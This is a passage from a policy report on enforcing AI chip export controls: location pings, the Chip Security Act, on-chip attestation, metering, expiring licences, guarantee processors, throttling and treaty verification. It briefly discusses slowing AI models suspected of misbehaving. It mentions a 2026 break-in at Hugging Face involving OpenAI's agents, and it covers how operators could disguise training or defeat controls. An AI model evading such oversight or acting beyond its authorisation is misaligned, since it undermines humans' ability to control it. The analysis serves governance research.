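An earlier paper, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gave a lower estimate. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne calculated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They wanted to combine it with a central chip registry. Their estimate cannot include a worldwide network of dedicated servers, because a different IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, is for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each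 per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Existing cloud servers might be cheaper, and a demonstration with H100 chips used some of Google's.

Neither figure appears to include the cost of investigators. If 2% of a million exported chips were offline for repairs or moving between sites at any time, 20,000 chips that hadn't been smuggled would fail to respond to a ping. Repeated pings would clear most of them, but investigators would have to look into the rest. Even so, these costs are small compared with the illegal trade. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025.

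CSET sees the main benefits as producing leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It advises BIS to let companies choose their own methods at first and to impose one only after a trial period. It also says a single organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest.

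### Inspections, company reports and pings

Nvidia already has a system, Fleet Intelligence, in which chips send signed reports about themselves. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for smaller cloud companies outside the United States, but did not give a start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the H100 or H200.

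| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | What happens between visits |
| Company reports (attestation) | Which enrolled chips are running, and where they are reported to be | Older chips, and any that a customer does not enrol |
| Pings from independent servers | That a running chip is within a certain distance | Chips in transit or storage, and who is using them |

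BIS could not inspect everything itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) says the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it in 2027. Avellar suggests using pings as the first check and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a company could stage it or use AI to fake it. Independent auditors could do some of the visits, though BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

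Pings reveal little before a chip is installed, and smugglers often divert chips while they are still passing through distributors. heise's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that officials have hidden trackers in some shipments, apparently to cover this stage. Trackers can help expose a particular smuggling ring but would be impractical for millions of chips. Checking who owns a buyer before the sale is cheaper and can reveal a link to a listed company, but not what the buyer does later.

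Officials can combine inspections with daily pings. Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 H100 chips for a data centre in Johor and sends 2,000 of them, worth about $60 million, to China. With only yearly inspections, the loss could go unnoticed for months. Daily pings would expose it within a day, because the missing chips would respond too slowly or not at all. Officials could then send an inspector with a list of the missing serial numbers, but they would probably not get the chips back.

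The company then rents its other 8,000 chips to a Chinese developer. At the sustained speed used earlier in the report, the chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 36 days. Every ping would look normal because the chips have not moved. Only know-your-customer rules could reveal the run. Enforcing the November rule on remote access therefore requires different evidence from enforcing a rule on smuggling.

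### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Republicans and Democrats sponsored a House version. The bill would make location checks, or something equivalent, a condition of exporting advanced chips. The first version gave the government 180 days to impose the requirement. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

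Under that version, chips sent to or moved within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the software built into a chip), hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so the Act does not guarantee that chips will be checked remotely.

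Rehman objects that the text does not require inspections to be random or at short notice. This is a weakness because a company that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it, as the implant maker PIP did for years. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without another vote in Congress.

Chip companies opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full study of technical feasibility before any legislation. Nvidia feared that foreign customers would distrust chips with tracking functions and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. Nvidia replied that its chips have no remote shut-off, a feature that location checks do not require.

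The claim that tracking is technically difficult has become less convincing. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by AI Frontiers, cites a former Intel firmware engineer who said Nvidia could add the function through a firmware update. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, that the requirements were technically doable. Foster is not a neutral source, but Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory also suggests that tracking is feasible.

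The security objection is more serious. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the Act would give attackers a new way into the chips and that Congress has barely debated it. Any function that accepts messages from outside can contain a flaw. Officials could limit the danger by keeping the function simple, letting outside experts test it, and allowing the landmark servers only to send a number and time the reply.

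### Three measures in the defence bill

Congress has attached the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. On that date the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still awaiting a vote, which Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported could come that week.

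The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200 falls below that level, so BIS could keep licensing it case by case. The defence bill would direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. This would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, which Nvidia says it supports.

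The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the bill but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that China can buy today. Of the three measures, this one most directly affects China's ability to replace American chips. Beijing had already condemned all three in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

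If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Blackwell ban would last until at least the middle of 2028. The Commerce Department would have until the end of 2027 to require location checks, assuming the final bill keeps the deadline from March.

### Whether controls slow China or spur it to make its own chips

Export controls have an immediate effect on supply. IFP, an American think tank, estimated how much AI compute each country would gain in 2026. If the United States exported no AI chips to China and none were smuggled in, it would gain 31 times as much compute as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a less powerful version of its Blackwell chips, the United States would gain less than four times as much. CNAS (2026) adds that while chips are scarce, each one that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

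Huang and others reply that controls give China a reason to build its own industry, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Huawei's rise at home after Nvidia's official sales paused fits this argument. But China has restricted imports of the H20 and H200 when the US government was willing to allow their sale, which it would not do if it were content to stay dependent. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to change China's drive for self-reliance.

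Controls may still have started that drive, and nobody can observe what China would have done without them. Rhodium Group's projections help to show how much depends on this. They give the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and the compute available to Chinese companies in 2030:

| | China's chip industry grows slowly | China's chip industry grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
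| Strict controls, well enforced | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead whether China's industry grows slowly or quickly. The only exception would be if the controls themselves caused the industry to grow quickly instead of slowly. The lead in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under either policy, although strict controls would still have produced a larger lead in 2027, at 12 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

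American chip sales alone are unlikely to determine how fast China's chip industry grows. China is already spending heavily on it, and its lack of EUV lithography machines limits production regardless of what Nvidia is allowed to sell. The case for controls is therefore stronger than the case against them, at least for the next few years. It is strongest when chip controls are combined with controls on chipmaking equipment, because the equipment controls slow the domestic industry that the chip controls encourage.

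A large lead in compute may translate into a lead of only a year or so in AI. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a twelfth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about 17 months, assuming it has equally good methods. A developer with a fifth of the compute could do so in about 11 months. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic's argument that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if controls slow China's too. A 17-month lead would allow several of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei has proposed, but not a long pause.

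## Building compliance functions into the chip

Location checks can show that a chip is still in Johor, but they cannot show what it computes or shut it down. Engineers have therefore proposed AI chips that report which software they run, count their own operations, or stop working when their owner no longer has permission to use them.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a working system or prototype exists, and "near-term" means engineers could build one without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. Most of the deployable mechanisms, such as cloud billing records, inspections and export controls, work outside the chip. Most functions inside the chip still need research.

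| Function | What current AI chips already have | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A secret key, start-up checks and signed reports | Protection against an owner with laboratory equipment | Near-term for commercial use, requires R&D for regulation |
| On-chip metering | Counters for operations, data traffic and power | Totals that an outsider can trust | Requires R&D |
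| Operating licences | Checks on the chip's built-in software | Logic that stops the chip when a licence runs out | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Separate parts that engineers could adapt | The complete processor and its sealed enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links | Very fast links within a group of chips | A limit outside the group that the owner cannot lift | Speculative |
| Adjustable slowing | Controls for clock speed, used to save power | Controls that no software can reach | Requires R&D |

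### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. The statement comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner and operating system should be unable to read or change. Nvidia's H100 has one. Nvidia fixes a secret key in each H100 at the factory. Whenever the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware and records a fingerprint of that firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.

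As in a location check, the regulator sends a random number for the chip to sign. The signed report also contains the fingerprint, which the regulator compares with a list of approved versions. The server's main processor can do the same for the software that manages the training. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using this method to create credible records of how a developer trained a model.

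A developer might eventually use attestation to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it did not use a forbidden dataset, without showing anyone the model. But a fingerprint only identifies a program, so someone the regulator trusts must first read the program and confirm that it does what the developer says.

Ansari identifies scale as the main limitation. Nvidia's protected mode on the H100 worked for single chips, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands working together. Nvidia has said later chips will protect larger groups. Protected areas also have a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, the version Intel built into its ordinary processors.

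With attestation, a regulator no longer has to trust the chip's owner, but it must trust the manufacturer that vouches for the chip and whoever checks the reports, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out. After the Megaspeed affair, some governments may not want Nvidia to do both.

### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip metering would let regulators check the training compute that developers now report about themselves. Nvidia's chips already contain counters that help engineers find out why a program runs slowly. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines one of these counters, which shows how busy the chip's matrix-arithmetic units are, with the clock speed. This gives an estimate of how much of its capacity a whole fleet is using, without any change to customers' software. The number of operations follows from it:

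operations = rated speed × share of capacity in use × time

A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second that runs at 40% of capacity for a day performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

A cooperative cloud company could therefore meter its customers with the chips it already has. The counters are much less useful when the owner wants to deceive the regulator, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist manipulation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of activity that don't depend on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters, such as how long operations take and how the chip uses its memory. These statistical signs can suggest that a chip is busy, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a training run crossed a legal threshold.

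Like chip-hour records, even a perfectly secure counter would not show which chips worked on the same model or whether they were training a model at all.

### Operating licences that expire

An operating licence is a time-limited cryptographic permission. A chip without a valid licence slows down or stops. In January 2024 the American research organisation RAND described a version called offline licensing, which Ansari summarises. When the licence expires, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the invented company's 87-day training run would take almost 24 years. Intel already uses a similar method in a product called Intel On Demand, which unlocks features customers have paid for.

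"Offline" means that the chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can load the licence from a storage device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), by the engineer James Petrie, argues that existing chips might support such licences within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need to check the manufacturer's signature on new firmware, block a return to older versions, and store data securely. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. But a licence check in firmware depends on a few components, so an owner who defeats it there has full use of the chip.

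Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across the whole chip instead. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control some simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data. They would work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The owner collects these numbers and sends them to the authoriser, such as a regulator.
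3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for those numbers. Its signing key never leaves its own premises.
4. Each block checks the signature and increases its allowance by a set amount.
5. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block controls. At zero, the block stops the operation, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The random numbers prevent an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip stores only the public key for checking signatures, so opening it would not reveal how to make new licences. Because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, a thief who unplugs a chip and takes it to another country would need a new licence there.

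The system is a dead man's switch that stops the chip unless someone keeps approving its use. Petrie considers this necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

The blocks would take up little space on the chip. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block might not be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even if each block needed three times as many, the blocks would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

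Having so many blocks makes the switch hard to defeat. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, the chance of succeeding with all 10,000 would be about one in 22,000. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a flaw in the shared design could expose every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on the same chip.

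Having many blocks also makes the chip less reliable. If a fault in any one block could ruin the chip's results, and one block in a million had such a fault, about 1% of chips would be unusable. Petrie accepts that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects the methods chip designers use for other repeated circuits to reduce the risk.

### How large an allowance to grant

Suppose a regulator wants chips to need a new licence every 30 days. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of an H100, uses this much in that time:

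10^15 FLOP per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

If 10,000 blocks each controlled an equal share of the arithmetic, each would receive an allowance of about 2.6 × 10^17 operations.

But chips do not reach their rated speed in training. At the sustained speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the allowance would last 75 days instead of 30. The invented company's 10,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP before they needed another licence, which is most of its training run and more than twice the EU's threshold. To check monthly, the regulator would have to grant about 1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip, or add an expiry date, which requires a clock that the owner cannot change.

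An allowance also limits each chip separately, so it does not limit the total computation used to train one model. Ten thousand chips with 10^21 FLOP each could train one model with 10^25 FLOP or a thousand models with 10^22 FLOP each. Petrie suggests that licences in later versions could cover only particular models or approved types of work, but has not yet designed these versions.

### The guarantee processor

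A more ambitious design could tell these cases apart. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. The combination is called a flexHEG. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore check what the AI chip was doing and block work that broke a rule.

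Guarantee processors could also exchange signed messages. In the invented company's data centre, they could add up the operations that 10,000 chips performed for the same model and produce a single statement, for example that training took less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would not learn the exact total or anything about the training method.

The rules would be software, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware. A rule could require a safety test during any large training run, or allow a model to run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. The party setting the rules could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. To keep the software current, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless an approved update was installed about every three months.

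Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses. The designers would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Petrie and Aarne list 25 goals for the system, including low power use, few false alarms and third-party checks for hidden functions. As a rough guide, they consider an extra 1–2% on the cost of a data centre acceptable in normal conditions, and 5% if regulations require it. They also suggest that another company could replace the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, with one that also acts as a guarantee processor. This would avoid waiting for chip makers to redesign their products, but an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a circuit on the chip.

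Nobody has built the complete system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. In the meantime, some existing technology could perform some of the system's functions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes flexHEGs as one point on a spectrum and argues that developers can protect model weights on current hardware.

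The guarantee processor could not detect what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Limiting the links between chips

Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, so slow links make large training runs inefficient. RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal, as Ansari describes it, would allow fast links only within a pre-approved group of chips. Another proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comments, would limit links outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A customer could then buy enough chips to run models but could not easily combine many groups to train a frontier model.

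A full set of updates for a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is 400 gigabytes, which would take at least 400 seconds to send over a single link at the proposed limit. Ordinary training exchanges updates after every step, typically every few seconds, so the limit would make it impractically slow.

Newer methods exchange updates far less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on computers in different places that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, a 400-second transfer would take up less than a fifth of the time. Companies have used such methods for models of up to 10 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training.

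These methods make link limits one of the weaker options. Ansari found no analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing, and no chip has such a limit built in. A government that adopted one might burden ordinary users for years after developers found a way around it.

### Slowing a running chip

Shutting down a chip stops everything on it, including harmless work. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) look for controls that would slow AI models by an adjustable amount while affecting other programs less. The controls are meant for cases where people suspect a model is misbehaving but aren't yet sure. Slowing the model would give them more time to investigate, or force it to switch to a smaller, less capable model.

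The Princeton team simulated an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, and tested ten ways to restrict it. They chose four that act on the chip's memory. Three restrict the L2 cache, a fast store that all the chip's cores share, and one restricts a smaller store within each core. The restrictions affect the two phases of inference differently. In the first phase the model reads the user's prompt, and in the second it produces the answer one token at a time.

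| Control at its strongest tested setting | Loss of speed in reading the prompt | Loss of speed in producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache sends data at one-eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |
| Each core's own store has one-eighth of its access points | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both phases by 80%, so the chip would need at least two controls. An agent that normally takes ten minutes to finish a task might then take about 50.

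The controls would add little circuitry, since each needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits. In the simulations of prompt reading, even the slowest control reached its full effect in about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The paper mistakenly converts this to 50 milliseconds. The team also ran six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics. The controls slowed five of these much less than they slowed the AI model. The exception was a simulation program that relies heavily on each core's own memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed almost everything.

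The paper supplies some of the engineering detail that Ansari found missing from earlier proposals, but nobody has built these controls into a chip. The simulations also covered only inference. Training relies on large matrix calculations similar to those for reading a prompt, so the same controls may work, but this needs testing. The controls are also useful only if someone detects the danger and signals the chip to slow down, and Ma and colleagues treat detection as a separate problem. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI would have had to notice what its agents were doing before such controls could help.

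Throttling is also unsuitable for stolen chips, because it depends on a signal that a thief can block. It works for chips in a data centre whose operator wants to control its own models. Expiring licences are better for chips whose owners may not cooperate.

### Security holes and lost keys

A system that can stop a chip gives attackers a new target. They could steal the signing keys and approve any use they liked, or destroy every copy of the keys and leave the chips permanently unusable. A broken connection to the authoriser could also halt legitimate work. The danger grows with the number of chips that depend on the same keys, which might include chips used by hospitals and banks.

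Petrie would make each licence last for days, so that if a connection broke, owners would have time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a storage device. Different batches of chips would use different keys to limit the damage if a key were stolen. Keeping backups of the keys in several places protects against their destruction but creates more copies that could be stolen. Petrie therefore recommends dividing control so that several organisations must cooperate to sign a licence. If any three of five organisations could issue a licence together, a thief would need to compromise three, and the system would survive the loss of two.

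These precautions make a catastrophic failure much less likely, but every licence request also sends data out of the data centre. Petrie estimates that the random numbers take up about 10 kilobytes, and notes that operators who keep their data centres offline may worry that the requests could leak secrets. A government can avoid most of these dangers by requiring only attestation or metering, which cannot stop a chip from running.

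### Losing foreign customers

Nvidia fears losing foreign customers over location tracking, and that concern is stronger for chips that another government can disable. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That description fits off-switches better, because engineers have demonstrated location checks on real chips. The Chip Security Act text that Rehman quotes would not require an off-switch.

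Supporters reply that these functions could also open markets. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that offline licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers they would otherwise have to refuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the features could also help buyers by protecting their model weights and training data from theft, and by letting them show that they have not passed chips to restricted organisations.

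The reply is convincing for customers who face restrictions, because a chip with conditions is better for them than no chip. A customer in an allied country who can already buy chips freely gains much less and has to accept a new dependence on the authoriser. If another supplier offered a comparable chip, a compulsory off-switch could well drive such customers to it. They would find it easier to accept reports that stay under the owner's control.

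### Who could shut the chips off

Ansari regards the main objection to remote shut-off as political. A few countries, above all the United States, would gain power over computing that other countries depend on, and could use that power in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, assesses only technical feasibility and explicitly leaves out such legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

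Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule. They suggest that licences might likewise need approval from all or a majority of the participating governments.

A chip with expiring licences stops when nobody renews them, so requiring more approvals for renewal can make the shut-off easier to abuse. If five governments all have to sign, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, no government can shut them down alone, but any one can keep a forbidden training run going. Requiring three signatures out of five is a reasonable compromise, since it takes three governments to approve a run and three refusals to stop one. Three allies could still act together against the other two.

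The compulsory software updates for guarantee processors raise the same problem, because whoever signs them can stop every chip by withholding the next one. The possible basic rules that Petrie and colleagues list include permanently allowing certain types of work, which could protect hospitals and small businesses from a political dispute. According to Ansari, nobody has yet worked out in detail how governments would share this authority, including who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one stopped responding.

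A system that only verifies claims avoids most of this. It would give governments evidence of a violation, and they would have to respond with fines, sanctions or a request to the cloud provider.

### Surveillance of users

Metering and attestation could show a government who is training models, how large the models are and perhaps what data they learn from. Any such records create a risk of spying. Some users, such as a group that analyses leaked documents about its own government, would also have political reasons to fear disclosure.

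Guarantee processors could limit what leaves the data centre to short statements, such as whether a run stayed below a threshold. The designers also want the hardware and software to be open so that anyone can check them for hidden surveillance. Independent laboratories would still have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the published design, because the factory might not have followed it.

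Petrie and colleagues add that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This is a weak defence, because a built-in reporting function would make surveillance cheaper and harder to avoid. The technology can keep the details of a training run private only if the law limits the questions officials may ask. With a flexible system, a later government could use a software update to ask for much more, unless people outside that government had to approve changes to the questions.

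### Tampering by owners

A chip's owner has physical possession of it and can tamper with it in private, with plenty of time. Ansari distinguishes between companies trying to avoid a fee or a report, well-funded criminal or private groups, and states. Companies would mostly look for flaws in the software, and manufacturers could stop many of these attacks by properly applying existing protections. Criminal or private groups could also attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can alter individual circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The more serious danger is that a state secretly changes the design before production, which would affect every chip.

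Petrie's main goal is to stop a covert project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. This target is sensible because a few unlocked chips would not be enough for a frontier training run. Ansari similarly argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. It should make cheating cost companies and private groups more than compliance, and leave evidence if a state cheats.

Petrie and Aarne explain that the right enclosure depends on its purpose. If a regulator only wants to verify claims, a seal that shows whether it has been opened is enough. Suppose a company has tampered with 1% of its 10,000 chips and an inspector examines 300 at random. If tampering always leaves visible signs, the inspector has about a 5% chance of missing every altered chip.

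A seal won't enforce a licence against an owner who doesn't care about getting caught, such as a government that openly seizes a data centre. Against such an owner, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can reach the controls, which makes false alarms much more expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth about $3 million at the price assumed earlier.

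Owners could also avoid all these functions by using chips that lack them. Most AI chips in use today have no off-switch or guarantee processor, and firmware updates could give only some of them weaker versions. Petrie and colleagues accept that some groups will always find computing power outside the system. A country with its own advanced factories could go back to making chips without these functions, and other countries would have to find those factories and data centres by other means.

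## Checking data centres and agreements between countries

A government that limits its own AI companies will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this problem into two tasks. The first is to confirm that a country uses its declared computing power as it says, for instance that a model came from the training run on record and passed its tests. The second is to confirm that nobody is using a large amount of undeclared computing power (thousands of AI chips running for months), whether in part of a known data centre or in a hidden one.

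A domestic regulator has the same tasks, but it can order a company to let inspectors in. A treaty partner sees only what the other government allows or what its own intelligence services find out.

### Power and satellite images

Utilities already meter electricity, so power is the easiest thing to check. At the rate given earlier, 10.2 kilowatts for eight H100s, 100,000 chips draw about 128 megawatts. If cooling, storage and networking add a quarter, the total is around 160 megawatts, as much as 125,000 American homes use. Nearly all the power turns into heat, which infrared cameras can detect from a distance.

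An analyst can use that figure to estimate the most a site could compute. At the sustained speed used earlier, 100,000 H100s finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. But the estimate depends on the type of chip. A server with eight of the newer B200s draws about 14.3 kilowatts, so the same power could run about 71,000 B200s, which together have the rated speed of 160,000 H100s. The meter also can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

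Slower training runs are much harder to notice. If a developer takes a full year, it needs far fewer chips:

| Training run lasting one year | H100 chips | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.13 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 13 megawatts |

A 13-megawatt data centre is visible to someone who knows where to look, but many ordinary factories use as much power. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

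### Inspections on site

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a registry. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no technological obstacle to periodic visits. But visits take a lot of staff and show only what is there on the day.

How often inspectors visit is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

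Similar numbers of visits to a data centre would leave long periods unchecked. If inspectors came on three random days a year, they would have a 78% chance of missing a given 29-day training run. With seven visits, the chance would still be 56%. Inspectors therefore need records of what the chips did between visits, and a way to tell whether the records are true.

### Telling training from other work

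The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier for software that recognises AI training from cloud providers' records comes from a 2022 experiment by Weiss and colleagues, in which users were not hiding anything. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that the result may not hold for frontier training in a commercial data centre.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested such software against disguised work in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, so Ansari's objection that nobody had done this is out of date. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways, then retrained the software to recognise the disguises.

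The software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall. In the hardest test, training runs were disguised using inside knowledge of an earlier version of the software, and the improved version caught between 43% and 87% of the disguises it had not seen before. When several chips trained together, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs. Training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and arithmetic uses energy.

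These results are encouraging for cloud providers that want to check their customers. They are weaker evidence that countries could check compliance with a treaty, because a government that owns a data centre could falsify the readings, and today's chips don't protect them well enough to prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari also tested at most eight chips at a time, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. Their software wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training, so a data centre running 1,000 such jobs would produce around 30 false alarms.

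*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could detect training by watching a chip's memory for the repeated changes to weights that training requires, and estimates that this method could take up to three years to develop. It advises against relying on numerical precision to identify training, because developers also train large models at low precision.

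### Re-running part of a training run

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a declared training run without repeating all of it. As Ansari describes it, the method combines records from the chips with records from the developer:

1. During training, software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights and stores a fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights.
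3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer shows which declared run each one came from.
4. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat some segments of the run and compare the results with the transcript.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run is a sign of hidden training. As with tampered chips, if 1% of a country's registered chips took part in it, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

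Re-running a sample of segments takes little compute compared with the full run. If the developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal segments and the inspectors repeated 100, the check would take 10^24 FLOP, or 29 days on 1,000 H100s. The inspectors would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment if 3% of the segments were false, but only a 39% chance if 0.5% were.

The method still needs research. Re-running a segment rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips working in parallel may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues list testing for data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an open problem. Because the transcript also contains the developer's most valuable secrets, they want small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard,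 but nobody has built these yet.

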